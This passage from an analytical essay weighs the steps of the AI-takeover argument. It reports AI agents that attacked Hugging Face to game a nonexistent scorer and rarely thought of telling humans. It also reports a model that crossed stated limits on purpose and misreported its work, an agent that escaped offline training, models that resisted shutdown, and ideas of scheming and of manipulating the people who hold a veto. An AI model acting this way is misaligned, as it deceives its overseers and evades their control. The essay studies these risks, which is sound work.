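They didn't stop there, because they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Hundreds of them spent days on ways to fool the scorer. On 11 July the search for information about the scorer turned into the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part. The investigators understand that no such scorer existed. OpenAI wasn't checking the records, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

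The investigators had AI systems sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
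| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of them was to learn about the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check this sorting carefully, so the exact figures are not very reliable. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), one investigator half-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation".

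Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but most of them carried on. A few held back, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Only three to six agents in the whole collection considered alerting a human, and none of them tried to.

Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to end their own run or make them fail, so that the others could learn from the result. One agent with much of its budget left hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It thought it had already spoiled its record with the scorer and so had little to lose.

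### What the attack shows about lasting goals

The agents clearly pursued goals in the sense that step 3 requires. They found ways round many of the obstacles they met. Their behaviour makes sense only if they held a mistaken belief about the scorer, so they were not following reflexes. They also looked for new routes that nobody had planned for them, so they were not what Grace calls weak pseudo-agents.

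The attack also suggests that a goal can outlast the agent that started with it. The agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. Bensinger had allowed for goals that several systems share, and this looks like an example.

The goal is harder to identify. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that before the investigation she thought the agents were trying to steal the answers to their tasks. She is an expert on AI risk, but she got the motive wrong when she knew only the outcome. She learned this from the agents' written reasoning, which does not always reliably show what produced an action.

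Cotra found the agents' motives so worrying that she said the incident felt "more than 50%" of the way to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months before. A reader of her post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may instead have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

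These explanations predict much the same behaviour in July but different behaviour in other situations. Developers could test them by cancelling an agent's task halfway through, telling it truthfully that nobody would read its record, or giving it an easy way to report that the task was impossible. An agent that was only trying to pass its test should change its behaviour in all three cases, while one devoted to the group might keep cheating.

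The incident also does not establish that the agents had a plan that lasted from one run to the next. On 6 July, before the main tests, OpenAI replaced the agents' message system, which erased what earlier agents had written. New agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July. They seem to have had the same tendencies as the earlier agents, as agents with similar training might, without any memory of them. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May.

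A tendency that reappears in every run differs from an ambition that builds over years, but the difference matters less as tasks get longer. An agent assigned to manage a company for a decade would have a decade-long goal, even if it cared about nothing beyond the job.

Before the investigators published their report, Boudry saw no evidence that the attackers had resisted being shut down, and said that the intervention by Hugging Face's security team had ended the attack. It did end the attack on Hugging Face, and the agents that lost access mostly noted the fact, waited or told the others. But some went back to hacking OpenAI's own systems, and that intrusion continued after 13 July. The lack of resistance is also weak evidence, because most of the agents in the attack stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably without warning or any chance to resist. Other agents had agreed to experiments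 that would end their runs, which does count against a general drive for self-preservation.

The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to study both questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If any runs did, developers might be able to change what those runs reward. Otherwise, developers would have less reason to think they could keep the misbehaviour out of the next model.

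## Whether their goals would differ from ours

A persistent machine would be welcome if its goals were good. Step 4 of the short argument is that people cannot reliably make those goals include human survival. Defenders of this step usually begin with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

### Possible minds and likely minds

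A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence might have a final goal as odd as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi forever. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a machine could use that skill for any end. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning, for example at getting all his operations scheduled for Tuesdays.

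This is the weak form of the thesis, that such minds are possible. Bostrom said in a footnote that he was claiming only logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might still be hard in practice. Step 4 needs a strong form, that the methods people actually use have a substantial chance of producing such minds. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes a "switcheroo" in which people defend the weak form and then rely on the strong one, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than they have shown.

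The complaint is fair, but the weak form is still useful. If it is true, intelligence alone won't make a machine kind, so people who want a kind machine have to make it kind. Bostrom also remarked that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That would partly support the strong form, and it was plausible in 2012, when many people imagined programmers writing a machine's goals by hand. Nobody writes a language model's goals by hand now, so the strong form needs other support.

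### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the case for existential risk to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The two philosophers think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which would make the argument invalid. Premise 1 is about general intelligence, which includes everything people can do with their minds. Premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal.

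Using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises doesn't obviously fix the argument. People can think about their goals and change them, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that it was a waste of time. A machine that surpasses us at every kind of thinking should be able to do the same, so premise 2 looks doubtful if it is about general intelligence. If the premises are about instrumental intelligence, premise 1 looks doubtful instead. A chess program deals only with the board, and to become dangerous it would have to take the wider world into account. Müller and Cannon think that doing so would already be general intelligence.

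Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent program that plays Go. Those who fear such a program assume it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and can even work out that killing everyone would improve its chances, but they seem to assume it can't think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon see no reason why it could have the first two insights but not the third. They still accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly, so they don't conclude that AI is safe.

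### Replies from the forum

One of the two philosophers posted the paper on the forum LessWrong and asked readers to look for mistakes. The most direct reply in the resulting discussion, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, is that the orthogonality thesis is about goals and does not limit what a machine can think. The Go program could consider every thought on the list, and believe many of them, without changing what it does. One commenter who believes in objective moral truths agreed that a superintelligence would probably discover that killing is wrong, but asked how knowing this would change its behaviour.

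Another commenter asked readers to imagine being trapped in a simulation where everyone they meet is an unconscious character, while the real human race is in prison. If white wins a certain game of Go, everyone goes free, and if black wins, everyone is tortured forever. A person in that position would bribe and deceive the characters to help white win, and no amount of reflection would change her mind. This shows that single-mindedness needn't be stupid. But she has an excellent moral reason to care about the game and the machine doesn't, so the example doesn't show that an arbitrary goal would survive reflection.

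A better reply in the discussion is that generally intelligent people have kept to very different goals. Andrew Wiles devoted years to proving Fermat's last theorem, a Buddhist may devote a lifetime to reaching nirvana, and Hitler pursued the destruction of whole peoples. Müller and Cannon could answer that such people would have agreed if they had reflected for longer, but would need to argue for that. One of the two said only that the results of reflection would not be random. A commenter replied that this isn't enough for safety, because machines might reflect and all conclude that humans had enslaved them.

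The discussion also weakened premise 1. A reader said that hardly anyone believes a superintelligence would *definitely* be out of control, though people do believe it could be. One of the philosophers replied that they had meant "definitely", but that the argument might not require it.

### Would a machine revise its goals?

The mathematician Olle Häggström gave a reason to expect that a machine would keep its goal even after reflecting on it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes the reasoning of a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible:

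1. Something prompts the machine to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal.
2. To answer, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals.
3. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips.
4. Keeping the old goal will usually lead to more paperclips, so it keeps the old goal.

In some cases, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would agree to change that goal. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine changes its goal, and promise 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first machine would then switch, because switching would lead to more paperclips.

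The weak point is step 3, which assumes that the machine has one definite final goal and judges everything by it. Häggström admits some circularity here, because whether such stable goals are possible is part of the dispute. People don't seem to have a single goal of this kind, and language models may not either. But a machine with unstable goals isn't obviously safer, since good goals could turn into bad ones as easily as the reverse.

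Häggström says reflection would protect us only if three things were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute all three parts.

Even a perfectly moral superintelligence might cause our extinction. Bostrom considered what would follow if only pleasure mattered morally. The superintelligence would then have a strong reason to rearrange all matter, including our bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically.

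Their objection succeeds against anyone who treats premise 2 as obvious for every kind of intelligence. It is much weaker against step 4, which is about what people can reliably make. Some chance that machines will reason their way to decent goals lowers the risk, but the risk would be negligible only if this were nearly certain.

### Counting goals

People often support the strong form with the counting argument in Erhardt's sixteen lines, that most possible goals are hostile to us and training is an unreliable way to select among them.

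In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope criticize a version of the counting argument that Carlsmith applied to scheming, in which an AI pretends to share our aims until it can safely pursue its own. According to that argument, a schemer could have almost any goal, while an honest machine must have one of a few, so it seems that training should usually produce schemers. Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 examples out of 100 million possible pairs. The number of ways to fill in the remaining answers has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those ways are nonsense. By the same reasoning, the network should get nearly every new sum wrong, but networks trained like this do learn to add.

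Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced some of the bad networks by rewarding networks for failing on new examples. These networks were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on others. Ordinary training avoids them, although they are close neighbours of the good networks and training could have found them.

Belrose and Pope argue that counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which says that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a straight line across the circle at random. The problem is to find the chance that the line is longer than a side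 of the triangle.

- If we choose the line's two endpoints at random on the circle, the chance is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles, the chance is 1/2.
- If we choose the line's midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle, the chance is 1/4.

Which of these answers is correct depends on how the line is chosen. Similarly, "most possible goals" has no definite meaning without a measure, a rule for how much weight each goal gets. The relevant measure is the one that training provides, and we can't find it by counting goals.

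A commenter defending the counting argument replied that friendly goals make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any measure, unless human values are built into the measure. The post's author answered that hardly any of the possible strings of DNA that would build something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but legs are common among intelligent animals because selection favours them. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up training that similarly favours leaving humans alive.

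The defender agreed that the answer depends almost entirely on how training changes the odds, and made up some figures to illustrate this. They put the chance of a friendly machine at roughly 20 per cent if it starts from a model trained on human text, and perhaps 50 per cent after further training. These chances are far higher than one would expect from the claim that almost all possible goals are hostile, though the figures aren't evidence.

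So counting alone can't establish the strong form. Belrose and Pope overstate what their parody shows, though, because developers can check whether a network adds correctly and discard it if it doesn't. They can't check in advance how a machine will behave when it first has a real chance to take control. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that networks that do well in training usually also do well on fairly different tests, but a chance for a machine to overpower its makers may differ from training far more than those tests do.

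### The comparison with natural selection

The other common argument, also in Erhardt's list, is an analogy with natural selection. Selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. Training might likewise produce AIs that want something other than what they were trained to do.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this analogy between natural selection and gradient descent in their 2025 book. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to them, objects that the analogy is closer to an extended metaphor than to an argument, and that they offer no testable theory. Gradient descent also differs from natural selection in several important ways.

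Natural selection changes genes, which only roughly determine how a brain will grow and what it will learn, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce a machine's behaviour. Gradient descent also gets far more feedback. It can correct every weight after each small batch of examples, while an animal's whole life affects selection mainly through the number of its surviving descendants. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made them care about it, but language models learn from an enormous amount of writing about what people care about. Developers can also choose the examples, test the result and start again, which evolution could not do.

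All this makes it easier to train a machine towards a chosen target, but it doesn't help if the target is wrong. If developers reward a machine for its score, precise training may make it very good at getting high scores. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July spent days trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist.

The analogy holds in that both methods select for results, whatever produced them. Belrose and Pope discuss Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. In a pond where most black dots are flies, selection can't distinguish the two. Belrose and Pope think the question is empty, because a frog that behaves correctly wherever it is likely to live is aimed at the right thing in every sense that matters. That is true as long as the frog stays in the pond. But the difference would matter a great deal in a room full of black plastic beads, and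 a machine far more powerful than any earlier model would also be in unfamiliar conditions.

### Are the known errors too mild?

Thorstad accepts that training will go wrong to some degree, but doubts it will go wrong enough to cause a catastrophe. By the usual definitions, a machine that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. A disaster requires a machine that hardly minds disempowering humanity, or that wants something else enough to do it anyway.

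Developers know of two main kinds of error. In reward mis-specification, they reward something that only resembles what they want. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns a goal that works in training but not elsewhere. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad points out that many of these examples come from very simple systems. He expects such errors to become rarer and smaller as machines train on a wider range of situations.

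He also thinks that the classic disaster stories assume a machine with a childish grasp of instructions. In one by Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everybody tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which was far from the best language model available. It refused and replied that its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

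Grace makes a similar point about the claim that human values are fragile. Yudkowsky argued that leaving out a single component of those values could ruin the future. If the dislike of boredom were left out, for instance, the best possible world might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace thinks this is the kind of mistake a person makes when writing a list from memory, like a child who draws a face and forgets the nose. Programs that learn from photographs hardly ever produce a face without a nose. She adds that people's values differ from one another's, so a future run by a machine whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than one run by strangers.

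She acknowledges an exception to her argument. Training might accidentally create a machine that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its developers want. More examples of good behaviour would then make the machine better at pretending, and its real values could be almost anything.

### Knowing and caring

The standard reply to Thorstad is that knowing what people value isn't the same as caring about it. A con artist, for example, has to know what his victims love and fear. Häggström imagines the Go program learning that killing everyone would reduce the world's happiness, and answering "Yes, but so what". GPT-4o's refusal shows that it can recognise the decent answer and give it in conversation, but not how it would behave if it were running a laboratory. A model that was only pretending would have given the same answer.

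This reply can also be taken too far. A model can know what people want without caring about it, but that doesn't mean it won't care. Developers train models to act on their knowledge of human wishes, which would be much harder if the models lacked that knowledge. Thorstad is therefore right that this understanding is good news, though how good depends on how often models act against what they plainly understand.

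There is now some evidence from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tested OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes continued after testers had told it that anything not listed was forbidden. In some runs it reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, because it judged the action harmless or because nobody had explicitly prohibited it.

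These results count against Thorstad, because the model understood the limit and crossed it. But OpenAI's usual safeguards weren't in place, and the model may have realised that it was in a simulation. If so, "harmless" was accurate, and the test is weaker evidence of what the model would do to real people.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the company's own tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond what it had permission to do without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite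 meet the bar".

OpenAI did not want any of this behaviour and had strong commercial reasons to remove it, but the faults may be connected to something it did want. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was less "lazy" than earlier ones, meaning less likely to slack off when a task became difficult, and OpenAI faced a choice between persistence and staying within limits. If training for one tends to damage the other, developers will keep facing this problem as long as customers want models that complete difficult tasks.

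But the tests found the faults, and OpenAI held the model back. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. If a later version stayed within its limits in ordinary use, that would be good evidence for Thorstad's view. Passing the tests alone would be weaker evidence, because training against a test can teach a model to recognise the test.

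OpenAI has already caught an agent misbehaving outside a test. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be working offline during training found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That was quick enough for a conversation with a chatbot, but an agent doing something more harmful could have done a lot of damage in that time.

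None of these faults is a goal that leaves out human survival. Exceeding one's permissions to finish a task is much closer to the bucket and the tomatoes than to turning the world into paperclips, and a training method that fails to teach fine distinctions about permission might still teach an AI not to kill people. But step 4 is only the claim that people can't do this *reliably*, and OpenAI, which has perhaps the most experience of the problem, doesn't claim that they can. In an earlier report quoted by Engadget, it denied that the industry had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

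## Whether differing goals would lead to human extinction

Step 5 of the short argument is that machines whose goals leave out human survival would disempower or kill us. Such machines would need a reason to act against us and the ability to succeed. Defenders of the argument rely on the instrumental convergence thesis to explain why machines would have a reason.

### From useful to catastrophic

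In Bostrom's version of the thesis, certain means would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed five: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Later writers added power. A machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi and one whose goal is to protect whales could both benefit from more computers, and neither could pursue its goal if someone switched it off.

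Thorstad finds two claims in this statement and adds a third, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe requires:

1. Goal Realization: certain things would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve, in a wide range of situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

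Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a much stronger claim than Goal Pursuit. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control of the human race.

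A defender can reply that step 4 gives us reason to think some machines will lack Thorstad's scruples. That is fair, but it means that convergence can't make up for a weak step 4. If training usually gives machines a decent concern for people, the fact that power is useful to them is no more alarming than the fact that money is useful to Thorstad. A lack of scruples isn't enough to make a machine seize power either, since good safeguards can deter it, just as good locks deter a thief with no conscience.

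*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic difficulty that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If an action promotes a goal just by making it more likely, then buying a lottery ticket promotes the goal of getting rich, even though few sensible people plan to get rich that way.

### A theorem about keeping options open

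Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) state part of the thesis mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves between states of the world, each with a reward, and an optimal policy is a plan that gets the agent as much reward as possible over time.

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or continue, which lets it choose among three others. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. There is then a three in four chance that the agent can reach the best outcome only by continuing. An agent that always chooses the best outcome will therefore usually continue, even though it does not value continuing for its own sake.

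The argument doesn't require drawing the rewards at random. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 10, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by counting rearrangements like these. Their general theorem covers environments in which one option offers a copy of everything the other offers, plus more.

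They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

where R(*s*) is the reward for being in the state itself, V*(*s*) is the greatest total reward that the agent can collect from there, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can pick any of three outcomes and stay there has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

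The theorem's proof doesn't assume that machines have instincts, so fear of power-seeking machines need not come from imagining them as animals or humans. But the theorem leaves much unproved about real machines.

The result by Turner and colleagues applies to optimal policies, and they left the extension to trained ones for later work. Training also doesn't shuffle rewards at random. Thorstad gives the example that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean it is only by luck that he isn't one. Similarly, developers who reward a machine for shutting down on request make some assignments of value much more likely than others.

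The count of outcomes can also be manipulated. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the small case had ten Dreamland outcomes instead of one shutdown outcome, Dreamland would contain the best outcome ten times in thirteen. If machines would choose Dreamland for this reason, engineers could make them safe by offering it. But a sensible machine might treat ten ways of counting sheep as much the same, in which case we can infer little from the original count about how it would treat shutdown. The argument from counting possible goals has the same weakness.

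Finally, the small case includes no people. The three outcomes open to an agent that continues might be planting oaks, planting elms and planting pines. Thorstad writes that Turner and colleagues conjectured, with little argument, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Choosing desires at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow concedes more to Bostrom's side than many critics would. He assumes that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires and that we should treat them as a random sample from all possible desires. He then asks whether rationality alone makes her more likely than chance to choose a given act, meaning a probability above 1/*n* if she has *n* acts to choose from.

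He finds three such biases. Sia will tend to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards surviving, acquiring resources, inventing technology or improving her own mind.

In the small case, the agent continued three times in four because continuing also brought more choices. If shutting down and continuing each led to a single outcome, random desires would favour each half the time. The bias is therefore towards having options, and it favours survival only when surviving brings more of them. In comments on a draft of the paper, Gallow pointed out that acts followed by more choices are also less predictable, which counts against them. He had no idea whether this effect or the bias towards options would be stronger in a particular decision. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan,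 Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

Gallow also distinguishes whether something is worth having from whether it is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much time and might well fail. Some people reply that such pursuits would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about Sia's desires. He is right that Sia's desires determine whether she minds spending a year on a project, but her chance of success depends on her abilities. The likelihood of failure is a good reason for people not to attempt world domination, but it becomes a weaker reason for machines as they improve.

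### Whether a machine would let us switch it off

The most obvious defence against a dangerous machine is to shut it down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks whether it would be hard to build a competent agent that shuts down on request when it would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, and that doesn't try to prevent the request. He thinks existing arguments haven't shown that it would be.

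In the most thorough experiment he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 managed to answer further problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. A prompt telling models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

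Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance to shutdown in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. The resistance also disappeared when they told the models that the purpose of the shutdown was to erase them and replace them with a more capable system, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive. Thorstad concludes that people should give clear instructions, and that a single study of a harmless task is weak evidence about catastrophes.

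That is a reasonable reading of these results, but the three models that resisted most date from 2025. Since then, clear instructions have not always been enough, as GPT-6 Astra's attack on simulated suppliers showed.

Thorstad also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It says that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad objects that a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when he asks. A machine could also treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. This works if the machine cares about human wishes and thinks it might be mistaken. A machine that is certain about a goal unrelated to human wishes would learn from the request only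 that someone was about to interfere.

Engineers have tried to keep agents from resisting shutdown by training them to be neutral about how long they run. Thorstad points out that this makes the agents less useful. In one simple game, an agent can press a button to get extra time to collect coins. An ordinary agent often learns to press it, while a neutral agent chooses at random between the short and long games, so it collects fewer coins on average. If machines rarely resist shutdown when it matters, developers would be giving up useful work for little added safety.

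### The human veto as a cost

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to derive an incentive to resist control without assigning probabilities to goals at all. In outline:

1. A machine regards its goal as settled and has to keep running for some time to achieve it.
2. People can cancel the goal or switch the machine off.
3. So there is some chance that they will do this before it finishes, which lowers how much of the goal it can expect to achieve.
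4. So, other things being equal, the machine does better if people are less likely to use their veto.

If there is a 5 per cent chance of a shutdown that would make the machine lose 100 units of whatever it values, the machine loses 5 units on average because of the veto. The argument doesn't depend on a random sample of desires, so it avoids disputes about which sample to use. Gallow's distinction between what is valuable and what is worth pursuing still applies to it. Clark accepts that an incentive of unknown size is not a prediction. A machine might make a veto less likely by obeying its overseers, becoming indispensable, influencing them or removing them, and it would compare the disadvantages of each option.

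The conclusion also doesn't apply to every machine, because one that was unsure of its goal, or expected people to correct its mistakes, could prefer to leave the veto in place. Clark and Thorstad therefore largely agree about which machines would be dangerous, and Clark concedes that nobody has established how common fully settled goals are.

The argument implies that a machine whose goal was for people to flourish couldn't achieve this by killing them, but it could manipulate the few who were able to overrule it. If 100 people held the veto on behalf of eight billion, any harm to those 100 would barely reduce the total flourishing.

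### Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

A machine with a reason to take control might not be able to. Grace imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, and Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob is more powerful because he benefits from the discoveries of millions of other people. By the same reasoning, a machine somewhat cleverer than any human would still have to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help.

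Society can also withhold from an AI much of what makes Bob powerful. An AI might have no property, wages or legal rights, and its owners would receive whatever it earned. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which suggests that intelligence doesn't override other advantages. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. Nobody can beat perfect play at noughts and crosses, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. People would also have AI tools without goals of their own, which would narrow the gap in ability between people and AIs that have goals.

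Grace adds that taking over the world takes a lot of effort compared with other ways to achieve most things. She would like some romance in her life, for example, and ruling the universe might help, but it would be a ridiculous way to get it. A machine might find conquest much easier than she would, but more ordinary methods might still be better.

The main reply is that there could be many machines rather than just one. Developers can run as many copies of a trained model as they have chips for. The copies are more useful because, as Hinton points out, they can share what they learn. If the Manhattan Project took about 300,000 years of human work, a million copies could do the same amount in under four months at human speed, or in about eleven days at ten times that speed. These estimates cover only the thinking, and building a uranium enrichment plant would still take time.

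Grace accepts much of this. She guesses that machines would be better than people at absorbing stored knowledge and at coordinating, and she thinks the total amount of machine thinking matters more than how clever any one system is. If all the AI in the world amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann, it probably couldn't take over, but it probably could if it amounted to a million modern civilisations. The share of that thinking spent on seizing power, rather than on assigned work, would matter too. Her doubts therefore count strongly against a sudden takeover by a single machine soon after it passes the human level, but much less against a gradual takeover by a very large number of machines.

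She also points out that a similar argument would seem to prove that companies will destroy us. Companies pursue goals that differ from ours, and they can do far more than any individual. A defender can answer that companies are made up of people, who can refuse orders or call the police. That is a good answer, but it makes the argument depend on machines being able to manage without human staff, which they can't yet do.

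### Checkpoints and human frailty

Many critics think that people would stop the process before it reached that point. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed two arguments of this sort from the popular press. According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, people could intervene at several stages:

- when they decide whether to build a superintelligence
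- before they give up control of the resources it needs, such as electricity and chips
- before they automate the whole economy
- before they give it access to weapons of mass destruction
- when it begins to pose a threat and they can still switch it off.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, we shouldn't build one. Others argue that a machine that relied on us for power and chips would want to keep us alive, just as we want to keep the plants that produce our oxygen.

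Swoboda and colleagues think that the later checkpoints offer little protection. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, win people over, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They find the first checkpoint more promising, but it would require people to recognise the danger in time and every developer to hold back. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

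The case against the later checkpoints is partly true by definition, since a superintelligence is far better than people at persuasion and planning and so can get past human guards. A less capable machine might not, and copies are of little use without suitable hardware. The first checkpoint also looks slightly better than it did in 2025, because OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI acted alone, and its decision doesn't bind its rivals. The argument concludes only that people are able to prevent the disaster, which leaves open whether they will.

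The Argument from Human Frailty starts from the premise that AI threatens humanity only when combined with human failings such as recklessness, malice and lack of foresight. If so, reducing those failings would reduce the risk. Since we have other reasons to reduce them, the argument's conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that better human behaviour would reduce many AI risks, but they don't think the conclusion follows. People may have to study AI takeover to learn which failings matter most. A disaster might also come from researchers who each acted sensibly, if someone later combined their results. A defender could count the careless combination as another human failing, but then every technological accident would be due to human failings and the premise would be uninformative. People may also be unable to overcome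 their failings well enough. Hinton and Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, disagree so much about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

These criticisms seem right. House fires need oxygen, but fire brigades don't try to prevent them by removing oxygen from the air. In any case, the frailty argument is about how to spend money on the risk, so someone could accept all of it and still think step 5 is true.

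### Losing control without dying out

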